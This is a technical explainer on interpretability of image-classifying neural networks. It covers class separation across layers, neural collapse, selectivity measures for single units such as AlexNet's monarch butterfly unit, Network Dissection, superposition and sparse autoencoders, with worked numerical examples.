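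He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a version that is less sensitive to this:

D = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, a form of inverse that also exists when the class means differ in only a few directions. This version counts the spread within classes only along the directions in which the class means differ. In the brightness example it stays at 0.25.

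### A constant improvement per layer

He and Su found that D often shrinks by about the same factor at every layer. After l layers,

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where D₀ is the value for the raw input and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. They call this the *law of equi-separation*. In a fully connected network with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

He and Su's main experiments used 1,000 small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers, and three training methods. If the law holds exactly, the logarithm of D plotted against the layer number is a straight line. The correlation between the two was −0.997 or stronger in all nine combinations of network and training method. However, they trained each network with five or seven learning rates and kept the one that followed the law most closely, so these correlations are best cases and don't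 measure how closely a typical network follows the law.

The law held only approximately in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. A simplified, almost entirely convolutional network followed it only with a suitable number of filters, 64 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The law was also less clear in ResNet-18 and in networks without batch normalisation, and it failed in the language model BERT. Before training, D could rise with depth, unlike the probe error in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network.

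Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, report that as many networks break the law as follow it. They varied how strongly the activation function bends and how much randomness training involves, mostly in fully connected networks with seven hidden layers. Randomness can come from wrong labels, small batches, a high learning rate, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The deep layers did most of the separating when the network used an ordinary ReLU and training involved little randomness, but the shallow layers did most of it when the activation function was nearly linear and training involved a lot of randomness.

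The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks. In one trained on handwritten digits without dropout, the deep layers did most of the class separation. Adding 5 per cent dropout spread the separation evenly across layers and raised the test accuracy, while 30 per cent shifted it towards the shallow layers and lowered the accuracy. An even spread usually went with the best test accuracy, but there were exceptions. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, the best ones did slightly more of the separation in their deep layers.

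In a 20-layer network, separation stopped improving between layers 14 and 18 and even got slightly worse. When Shi and colleagues removed every layer after the thirteenth and trained a new output layer, the shortened network still classified 89.6 per cent of test images correctly.

The scatter ratio can fall without the class becoming easier to read. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the ratio falls at least at a linear rate across the layers of a trained network with no nonlinearity. In such a network, each layer's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on the raw input can match any linear probe on a deep layer. The layers reduce D by shrinking irrelevant variation, just as turning down the brightness filter would.

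He and Su infer from their law that a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, because each layer contributes only a little. This is plausible for a deep network, but the law describes whole layers and would also hold if two or three filters in each layer did all the separating.

### Training data and new data

A network can separate the classes of its training images without learning anything that applies to new ones. The output layer is linear, so if a network classifies every training image correctly, the classes must be linearly separable in its last hidden layer, even if the labels are meaningless. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, and these networks also reached almost perfect training accuracy.

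Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues long after this point. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures, seven image datasets and many learning rates. As training went on, the activations in the last hidden layer approached a very regular arrangement, which they call *neural collapse*:

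- All training images of a class produce nearly the same activations, so Σ_W approaches zero.
- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), which is an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes.
- The output layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean, measured from the overall mean.
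- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues link this arrangement to better performance on new images, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still says it can improve generalisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give good reasons to doubt this. In their experiments, the activations usually collapsed for training images but not for test images. Larger training sets made the test activations cluster more tightly and the training activations less tightly. They also point out that a network can collapse perfectly on its training data and still answer at random on anything else.

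More separation can be harmful. Hui and colleagues found cases where stronger collapse on the training data made the last layer's features less useful for a new task. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that excessive separation can cause overfitting, because features that apply to new data require some overlap between the classes.

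The same caution applies to the law of equi-separation. One of He and Su's 20-layer networks followed it closely on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of −0.997, and classified all its training images correctly, but its test accuracy was 23.85 per cent, when guessing would give 10. He and Su also found a rougher version of the law on test images. Shi and colleagues found that training and test curves had similar shapes, but this does not guarantee that the classes are equally far apart in both sets.

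### Single filters and whole layers

Morcos and colleagues measured single filters instead of whole layers and found that the filters' selectivity index rose with depth, both in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. This fits the probe results, but the two measurements are not interchangeable. Part of the rise could come from rarely active filters, since a filter that fires on a single image gets an index of 1. Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels would show how large this effect is.

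A layer can separate the classes well even when no single filter does. In the three-stage example, ReLU(x) detects only half of class A and ReLU(−x) detects the other half. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that a linear rule can separate the classes if every input in class A activates at least one ReLU unit that outputs zero for all of class B. The sum of those units' outputs is then positive on A and zero on B. A layer with more random units is more likely to meet this condition, which may help explain why untrained layers can improve a probe's accuracy.

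Combining filters can also cancel out variation unrelated to the class. Suppose one filter outputs the brightness of an image, which varies between 0 and 10 in both classes and averages 5. A second filter outputs the brightness plus 1 on class A and the brightness on class B. Their selectivity indices are 0 and 0.09, and neither output alone is a good predictor of the class. Subtracting the first output from the second gives exactly 1 on class A and 0 on class B.

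Many weak preferences can also separate the classes when combined. For example, each of 100 filters might have mean responses to A and B that differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve and the two classes are equally common, the best threshold on one filter is right 54 per cent of the time. If the filters also vary independently, the class means of their sum differ by 2 standard deviations, and the best threshold on the sum is right 84 per cent of the time. Filters in a real layer share some of their variation, so a plain sum would usually gain less. Morcos and colleagues cite brain studies in which researchers accurately predicted task information from groups of neurons that were individually not very selective.

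Even perfect neural collapse does not require class-specific filters. Here are the outputs of three filters for four classes:

| Class | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The class means are equally far from the overall mean and have equal angles between them, as neural collapse requires. Each filter responds equally to two classes and has a selectivity index of 0.5, but any two filters together identify the class. A layer with one dedicated filter for each class would have the same geometry, but every filter would have an index of 1. Measurements of how well a layer separates the classes would be the same for both layers, so they don't show whether individual filters specialise.

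### How t-SNE plots can mislead

Papers often support claims about separation with t-SNE plots, like the one for the bearing classifier. For each image, t-SNE converts the distances to all other images into weights pᵢⱼ, which are large for near neighbours and almost zero for the rest. It adjusts these weights so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the *perplexity*. It then arranges the images on a plane, computes similar weights qᵢⱼ from the new positions, and moves the points to make

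Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

as small as possible.

Separating two close neighbours adds much more to this sum than misplacing two images that were already far apart, so neighbourhoods are more trustworthy than the distances between clusters. Cluster size also means little, because the adjustment for perplexity makes dense and loose groups look alike. With a low perplexity, even random noise can form apparent clusters. A different random start can also change the layout.

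The distances include all filters, even those unrelated to the classes. A filter that responds strongly to brightness could scatter two classes across the plot even though a probe would separate them perfectly. Conversely, clear clusters may reflect the patient or the scanner rather than the class.

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* applied t-SNE to the averages of the last layer's 256 maps for the test scans, with a perplexity of 30 and a single random seed. Scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, formed a compact cluster. Yet 285 of the 1,137 scans that the network labelled as drusen belonged to other classes. Scans with abnormal blood vessel growth split into three groups, which could be forms of the disease, groups of patients or an artefact of t-SNE. The plot covers only one layer, so it cannot show whether separation improves with depth.

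### Controls for a comparison of layers

A better test for the retinal network would be to train a probe on each of its eight layers and compare the probes' accuracy on new patients. The paper divided its data by image, so the analyst would first need to retrain the network with the data divided by patient. Keeping the test patients out of the probes' training data alone would not be enough if the network had been trained on images from those patients.

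The probes should also have the same number of inputs. With n filters, a linear rule can divide any n + 1 images into any two groups, unless some of the images happen to line up. The last layer of the retinal network could therefore separate 257 scans even if their labels were meaningless, compared with 33 for the first layer. Drawing 32 filters at random from each layer, several times, removes this advantage. It also discards much of what the deep layers contain, so the analyst should report the results for all filters as well.

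Random labels can show whether a probe recognises patients instead of diseases. The analyst gives each patient's scans a single random label, then trains a probe on some of each patient's scans. If the probe predicts the labels of the remaining scans better than chance, the layer contains information that identifies patients. The probe's accuracy on new patients should fall to chance.

The analyst should then run the same probes on several untrained copies of the network. If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points from the first layer to the last in the untrained copies and by 30 in the trained network, training accounts for at most about 20 points of the rise. The comparison should also include several trained networks, because the paper reports only one training run and Shi and colleagues' results show that training settings can change which layers separate the classes.

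## The AlexNet unit labelled a monarch butterfly detector

A layer can separate the classes well without any specialised units, but researchers have also reported single units that seem to detect one kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested such reports in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* by applying several selectivity measures to the same AlexNet units. In their main example, 59 of a unit's 60 strongest responses are to photographs of monarch butterflies. Those 59 are under 5 per cent of the butterfly photographs in the data, although they make the unit look like a near-perfect butterfly detector.

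The unit, fc6.1199, is in the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones. It computes a weighted sum over all the feature maps from the preceding layer and passes it through a ReLU, so it outputs one number per image and has no feature map to average. The measures below work the same way for a convolutional filter once the analyst has reduced its map to one number.

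Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, of which 1,241 show monarch butterflies. This choice probably makes the unit look like a better detector than it is, because it leaves out the monarch photographs that the network misclassified.

### Where the term "object detector" comes from

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network similar to AlexNet to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed online workers the parts of 60 images that activated it most strongly. The workers named what the images had in common and marked those that did not fit. A unit's *precision* was the percentage of images that did fit. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent, and many of those in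 the deeper layers responded to objects. In the last pooling layer, 15 units detected buildings and six detected lamps, although the network was trained only on scene labels.

Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels instead of workers. They took the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and counted how many belonged to the most common class. This test is narrower. The workers could have described a unit that responds to all dogs as a dog unit, but ImageNet gives each breed its own class, so the same unit would get a low score. Unit 1199 would still easily qualify as a butterfly detector by the 75 per cent standard.

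### Precision, recall and informedness

To treat a unit as a detector, the analyst picks a threshold and counts the images above it. For butterflies, a *hit* is a butterfly above the threshold, a *miss* is a butterfly below it, and a *false alarm* is any other image above it. Then

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms),

recall = hits / (hits + misses),

and *specificity* is the share of the other images that stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, but can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Gale and colleagues used three ways of choosing the threshold:

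- *Precision over the top 60* places it just below the 60th-strongest response.
- *Recall at perfect precision* places it at the strongest response to any image from another class, so that there are no false alarms, and reports the share of the class above it.
- *Maximum informedness* tries every threshold and every class, and keeps the highest value of recall + specificity − 1.

Informedness is recall minus the share of other images above the threshold. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often on the class and on other images.

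Of the 60 images that activate unit 1199 most strongly, 59 are monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Those 59 are drawn from 1,241 monarch butterflies, so recall at that threshold is 0.05. The unit's selectivity index is about 0.92. Another 72 butterflies, 5.8 per cent of the total, give an activation of exactly zero. The rest give activations between zero and the unit's maximum of 95, and the mean for all the butterflies is 39.2. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) studied the same unit earlier in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*. They point out that zero is by far its most common response to a butterfly, and that people can easily recognise the butterflies in the paper's zero-activation examples.

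The unit is still strongly related to the class. It outputs zero for 596,734 of the 721,536 images, or 83 per cent, so a butterfly is far more likely than a typical image to activate it. Its selectivity index is 0.92, which means that its mean response to butterflies is 24 times its mean response to all other images. Its maximum informedness is 0.82.

### Why almost all of the alarms are false

Gale and colleagues report that the unit has a false alarm rate above 99 per cent at the threshold that gives this informedness. By "false alarm rate" they mean the share of images above the threshold that are not butterflies, which is 1 minus precision. The term usually means the share of non-butterflies that are above the threshold, which cannot exceed 18 per cent if informedness is 0.82.

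The share of alarms that are false can be very high even for a good detector, because only one image in 581 is a butterfly. If 90 per cent of the butterflies and 8 per cent of the other images exceed the threshold, informedness is 0.82. The unit then produces 1,117 hits, but also 57,624 false alarms from the 720,295 other images, so about 98 per cent of its alarms are false. With 1,000 butterflies and 1,000 other images, the same unit would produce 900 hits and 80 false alarms, so only 8 per cent of its alarms would be false.

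Gale and colleagues do not give the recall behind the 0.82, but several values are possible:

| Recall | Other images above threshold | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3% | 1,055 | 21,609 | 95.3% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 1,117 | 57,624 | 98.1% |
| 0.942 | 12.2% | 1,169 | about 87,900 | 98.7% |

The last row sets the upper limit on recall, because the 72 butterflies with zero activation cannot exceed any useful threshold. That limit is 1,169/1,241, or 0.942. The reported figure of more than 99 per cent is therefore slightly too high for an informedness of 0.82. Counting every non-zero response as an alarm would give about 99 per cent, but would lower informedness to 0.77. For another monarch unit, which has the highest informedness of any unit at 0.91, the same check gives a maximum of 98.1 per cent, but Gale and colleagues again report more than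 99. These discrepancies are too small to affect their argument.

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms on these images. If it caught 99 per cent of the butterflies and reacted to only 1 per cent of the other images, 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. With a recall of 0.90, the unit could react to no more than about one in 645 of the other images if at least half of its alarms were to be correct. The high share of false alarms is an obstacle to using the unit alone as a butterfly detector, but it is largely due to the rarity of butterflies among 1,000 classes.

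### The other units in AlexNet

The 2019 study compared three layers using the top 100 images for each unit instead of the top 60.

| Layer | Units examined | Mean precision over the top 100 | Mean selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 5 (conv5) | 233 | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| First fully connected layer (fc6) | 2,738 | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Second fully connected layer (fc7) | 2,239 | 15.4% | 0.85 |

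The butterfly unit is therefore an extreme case. For a typical conv5 filter, only about ten of the top 100 images share a class. This is still more than chance would produce, since 100 random images from 1,000 equally common classes would rarely include more than two or three from the same class.

Mean recall at perfect precision was below 0.25 per cent in all three layers, which is close to the lowest possible score. A unit's most activating image always belongs to some class, and classes average about 722 images, so that image alone gives a recall of about 0.14 per cent.

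In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One reason is that the index compares a unit's activation for one class with its average for the other 999. A unit that is inactive for most images has a very low average, so many classes can have a high index at once. Gale and colleagues recalculated the index for each unit's second-highest class and got nearly the same values, with a mean of 0.82 in fc6. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class in its top 100 images was "orangutan", with 14, so it would be misleading to call it a maypole unit.

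The 2020 study also tested three convolutional filters from newer networks on ImageNet, which has three classes of bus. Network Dissection, a method that compares the parts of an image that activate a filter with the image's labelled regions, had identified these filters as the best bus detectors in their networks.

| Network and training data | Precision for buses | Selectivity index | Mean for buses | Mean for other images |
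|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.0 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

On average, the first filter responds three times as strongly to buses as to other images, yet none of its 60 strongest responses is to a bus. Gale and colleagues reasonably conclude that it is not a bus detector. But Network Dissection measures whether a filter responds at the location of a bus within an image, and counting the buses among the top 60 images does not test this.

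### How strict the standard should be

Gale and colleagues compared AlexNet with small recurrent networks in which Jeffrey Bowers, one of the team, had earlier found units that separated one letter or word perfectly from all others. Those networks had to hold several items in short-term memory at once, and Bowers and colleagues argued that such "grandmother cells" keep the items from blending together. AlexNet handles one image at a time, and Gale and colleagues found no such units in its hidden layers. They note that the difference could also come from the recurrent networks' small size.

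Recall at perfect precision is too strict a test of whether a unit is a detector, because it depends on the strongest response among more than 700,000 images from other classes. One mislabelled photograph, or one with a butterfly in the background, could reduce recall to almost zero. AlexNet's goldfinch output unit, which is trained to recognise goldfinches, scores only 8.4 per cent before the softmax, although nearly all goldfinches activate it more than most other images do. The best hidden unit in the 2020 study, a monarch unit in fc7, scores 8 per cent. After the softmax, which compares the scores of all 1,000 classes, the goldfinch unit scores 95.2 per cent. The network does not need the unit to separate goldfinches perfectly from other images, because an image of another class that strongly activates it is still classified correctly if the correct class scores higher.

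Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is a matter of terminology, and propose a milder standard as one reasonable option. At some threshold, the unit should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so both recall and precision should exceed one half. Neither threshold they describe for unit 1199 meets this standard, because the top-60 threshold has a recall of 0.05 and the threshold for maximum informedness has very low precision. A threshold between the two might meet it, but an analyst would need to calculate precision and recall at every threshold to find out. Zhou and colleagues published precision–recall curves for some of their object units, measured on images with labelled objects, so their evidence was not limited to the top 60.

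Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, defend the term "detector" using a filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The network was trained to classify scenes, without object labels, but this filter responded to airplanes. A single threshold on its strongest response distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the others with a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1, or 0.71.

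The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 is higher, so the two groups disagree about what to call such units even though their numbers are similar. If the airplane filter produces misses and false alarms at equal rates, about 99 per cent of its detections would be false on a set with 1,000 equally common classes. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Bau and colleagues used images from a dataset that the network had not been trained on, while the butterfly unit is one of the best of several thousand and was scored on images that AlexNet had classified correctly.

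A unit can be useful without being a good detector. Suppose again that the butterfly unit fires on 90 per cent of butterflies and 8 per cent of other images. Before the unit's response is known, the odds that an image is a butterfly are about 1 to 580. If the unit fires, the odds rise by a factor of 0.90/0.08, or about 11, to roughly 1 to 52. If a second unit with the same performance and independent errors also fired, the odds would rise to about 1 to 5, and a third would make a butterfly more likely than not. The network therefore does not need a dedicated butterfly unit, although shared errors would reduce the gain from combining units, as with any group of weak filters.

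This calculation shows only what later layers could do with the unit's response. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Even the measure that best matched the effect of disabling filters had a rank correlation with that effect of only 0.29 in magnitude. The number of filters classed as selective also depended on the measure, and was lower when each filter's map was averaged than when its maximum was used. Yet classifiers trained on 96 filters chosen by each measure identified faces about equally well, so many different sets of filters may contain enough information for the task.

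### What people see in synthesised images

Another way to label a unit is to generate images that activate it strongly, a method called *activation maximisation*. Gale and colleagues used a second network that produces realistic images, adjusting its input in 200 small steps to make a chosen AlexNet unit respond more. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a grid. Volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. Five or six of the 333 volunteers rated each of the 3,299 grids.

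| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, label matches the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of these, label matches the class with the highest selectivity index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

Under 5 per cent of the units in conv5 and fc6 produced images that most volunteers recognised as an object, compared with 59 per cent in the output layer. The output layer is a useful control because each of its units has a known class. The method can often reveal that class, but it still fails for about 40 per cent of the units.

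Recognisable images were also a poor guide to a filter's class in the hidden layers. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for filter 183 in conv5, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its highest selectivity index was for "monitor". However, 4.3 per cent of the 256 filters in conv5 is only 11, so the layer's percentages for matching labels are very uncertain.

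Volunteers were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a filter that reliably detects stripes would have failed this test. The low figures therefore do not mean that 95 per cent of hidden units respond to nothing recognisable. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, workers could answer "stripes", which is one reason their results look much more favourable.

### Which measure answers which question

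Precision over the top 60 shows what activates a unit most strongly, but not how the unit responds to the rest of the class. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found a similar problem in language models. It examined features, which are patterns of activation that a second network extracts from a model, and found that many with a clear interpretation often failed to respond to new text resembling the text that activated them.

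In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit. They made correct labels too broad or too narrow and checked whether each measure's score fell, as it should if the measure is reliable. The results below use "precision" and "recall" as Gale and colleagues do; Oikarinen, Yan and Weng swap the two terms.

Checking only the most activating images failed the test with broader labels. If a unit responds to all pets and nothing else, "animal" fits its top images as well as "pet" does. Informedness, rescaled as balanced accuracy, failed the test with narrower labels. Suppose a unit fires on all 1,241 butterflies and nothing else, and the analyst removes the butterfly label from half of them. Informedness falls only from 1 to 0.999, because about 620 false alarms are very few among 720,000 images. Informedness would therefore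 hardly distinguish a pure butterfly unit from a polysemantic one that also fires on something else equally rare.

The *F1 score*,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

passed both tests. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.67. For unit 1199 at the top-60 threshold it is only 0.09, because high precision cannot make up for very low recall. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every threshold, also passed, as did the ordinary correlation between a unit's activation and the label. On output units and others with a known correct label, correlation was the best of the measures at separating correct labels from incorrect ones.

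The choice depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| What do the strongest responses have in common? | Precision over the top 60 |
| Is the average response higher for this class than for the rest? | Selectivity index |
| How much of the class activates the unit more than any other image does? | Recall at perfect precision |
| How well does the unit separate the class from the rest, regardless of how common the class is? | Informedness |
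| If the unit fires, how likely is the class? | Precision at that threshold, with realistic class frequencies |
| Can the unit find most of the class with few false alarms? | F1 score or precision–recall curve |

All of these measures summarise the unit's responses to each class, so the minimum check is to plot those responses in full. Gale and colleagues use a *jitterplot*, in which each image is a point placed horizontally by the unit's activation and vertically at random, to reduce overlap. Unit 1199 has a precision of 0.98, but their plot shows that its activations for butterflies range from zero to the maximum, and that those for other images cover much of the same range.

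A jitterplot can mislead if it hides how common the classes are. Bau and colleagues plotted 1,000 airplane images and 1,000 others for their filter, which makes the difference between the groups easy to see but makes false alarms look much rarer than they would be in ImageNet. Plotting every image has the opposite problem, because 720,000 points can hide 1,241. A histogram for each class, scaled to the size of the class, avoids both problems if the analyst also states the number of images in each class and the share with an activation of exactly zero, where points pile up. The plot should also show the classes with the next-highest means separately. For unit fc7.0, this would show that the unit responds almost equally to "maypole" and "chainsaw".

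## Describing a filter from its strongest responses

The butterfly unit was easy to test because ImageNet has a class for monarch butterflies. Many filters respond to features that no class label covers, such as fur, stripes or a curved edge, so researchers describe them in words instead. A description like "detects curly fur" implies how the filter will respond to any image, but it is usually based on the few images that activate the filter most.

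### Top-activating and synthesised images

The traditional method is to look at the nine or 20 images that activate a filter most strongly and name what they have in common. These *top-activating inputs* are quick to find, but they often make a filter look more specific than it is. Suppose a filter responds to anything round, and clocks activate it slightly more than wheels or plates do. If the dataset has enough clocks, all nine images will show clocks, and the analyst will call the filter a clock detector.

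Images synthesised by activation maximisation do not depend on which photographs the dataset contains, but they may look nothing like photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make a filter's synthesised image unrelated to the filter's behaviour on ordinary photographs, while barely changing the network's accuracy.

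They also found a problem in InceptionV1, an image network that nobody had tampered with. They synthesised images for its output units and compared the activations from these images with those from real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, a synthesised cat differed from real cats about as much as photographs of other classes did. It became more similar only in the last third. A synthesised image can therefore activate the right output unit by a different route through the network than photographs do.

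The difficulty is partly mathematical, because the highest point of a function is little guide to the rest of it. Two filters could respond most strongly to the same striped image, even if one responds to all stripes and the other responds almost as strongly to faces. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest responses does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's response will be nearer the top or the bottom. The images may still be informative for many filters, because the proof only rules out a guarantee.

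### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person naming the images with a calculation. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and added colour names automatically. They then labelled each filter as follows:

1. Record the filter's feature map for every image.
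2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of all the values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the area of each of 1,197 concepts.
5. Give the filter the label of the best-matching concept, provided the match is good enough.

The score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the filter and the concept share divided by the area that either of them covers. Here is a small image containing a lamp:

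| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | lamp | lamp | – |
| Row 2 | – | both | both | filter |
| Row 3 | – | both | lamp | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | – | – |

The lamp covers six cells and the filter is active on four. They share three cells and together cover seven, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. Network Dissection adds up the shared areas and the combined areas over all the images before dividing. If the filter were inactive in all the other images, and the lamps there covered 67 cells, the score would be 3/74, or 0.041. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, so this one would still qualify.

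*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of filters pass it even in the network that did best. The threshold is low, but partly because the filter's active area is so small. Suppose a filter is active on exactly 0.5 per cent of the area being scored. What a score of 0.04 means then depends on the size of the concept:

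| Area the concept covers | Highest possible score | Share of the active area on the concept at a score of 0.04 | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.025 | not reachable | 20% |

A filter that just passes the threshold does far better than chance, but if the concept is small, 92 per cent of the filter's active area could lie outside it. A filter that perfectly detected a very common concept, such as sky, could fail. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more, so their comparisons between networks are more reliable than the label of any one filter.

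"Network Dissection" also tested its labels with human raters. They saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a filter in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among filters that people had been able to describe consistently, raters accepted 37 per cent of Network Dissection's labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. They accepted 82 and 91 per cent of the descriptions written by people. One reason for the gap is that the method can only use labels from a fixed list. For example, it labelled one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

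Picking the best of 1,197 concepts also favours matches that occur by chance. *Net2Vec* (2018), which compares single filters with combinations of filters, scores its chosen filters on separate validation images.

*Network Dissection* tested whether it makes sense to label single filters. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each output with a weighted sum of all 256. A rotation can be reversed, so the mixed outputs contain the same information and separate the classes equally well, but they matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Single filters therefore match nameable concepts much more often than random combinations do.

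*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that followed Network Dissection, which is now mainly a baseline. Some allow logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or dog". CLIP-Dissect needs no hand-marked images and matches filters with words using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Others have a language model write the description, and one of these, MAIA, lets the model edit images and test its guesses. Linear Explanations describes a filter as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

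### Polysemantic filters and superposition

A weighted sum is useful because many filters are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. One filter in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Whether patterns count as unrelated depends partly on the observer. A filter that responds to cats and dogs detects one concept if the observer groups them as mammals, but two if the observer separates them by species.

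One explanation for polysemantic filters is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has filters. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of stripes. Suppose a layer has two filters and has to represent three features. Stripes activate filter 1, wheels activate filter 2, and fur activates both. The next layer can recover all three features with three ReLU filters:

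| In the image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Stripes: ReLU(F1 − F2) | Wheels: ReLU(F2 − F1) | Fur: ReLU(F1 + F2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes and wheels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the last row shows, the next layer can't distinguish an image with both stripes and wheels from an image with fur. If each feature appears in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, this mistake affects only about one image in 10,000, which may be acceptable in return for representing an extra feature.

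If three classes are defined by these features, each filter responds equally to two of them and has a selectivity index of only 0.33, but the two filters together identify the class. A search for a single filter that carries the information about fur would fail, because that information depends on both filters. If fur activated filter 1 slightly more than stripes did, the top-activating images would all show fur, and the analyst would never see that the filter also responds to stripes.

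The example depends on features that are rare and unrelated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has used such idealised features. In photographs, features often occur together, as wheels and windscreens do.

A polysemantic filter also doesn't prove superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Before the ReLU, two filters could represent stripes as (1, 1) and wheels as (1, −1). Both filters would respond to both features, but the layer would have no more features than filters, and adding or subtracting the two outputs would separate the features perfectly.

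### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations z and computes a much longer list f(z), in which nearly every value is zero. It then reconstructs the activations as

ẑ = f(z)W + b.

Each row of W is a pattern of activation across the layer's filters, and training adjusts these patterns to reconstruct the activations well with only a few in use at a time. In the example above, the ideal rows would be (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for wheels and (1, 1) for fur. When stripes and wheels appear together, the autoencoder would still encode them as fur, because the layer's activations are identical in the two cases.

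Researchers use these patterns to recover object parts, textures and other attributes in vision networks, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). The patterns still need labels, which again usually come from the top-activating images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes strengthening one pattern inside the vision network and having a language model describe the result.

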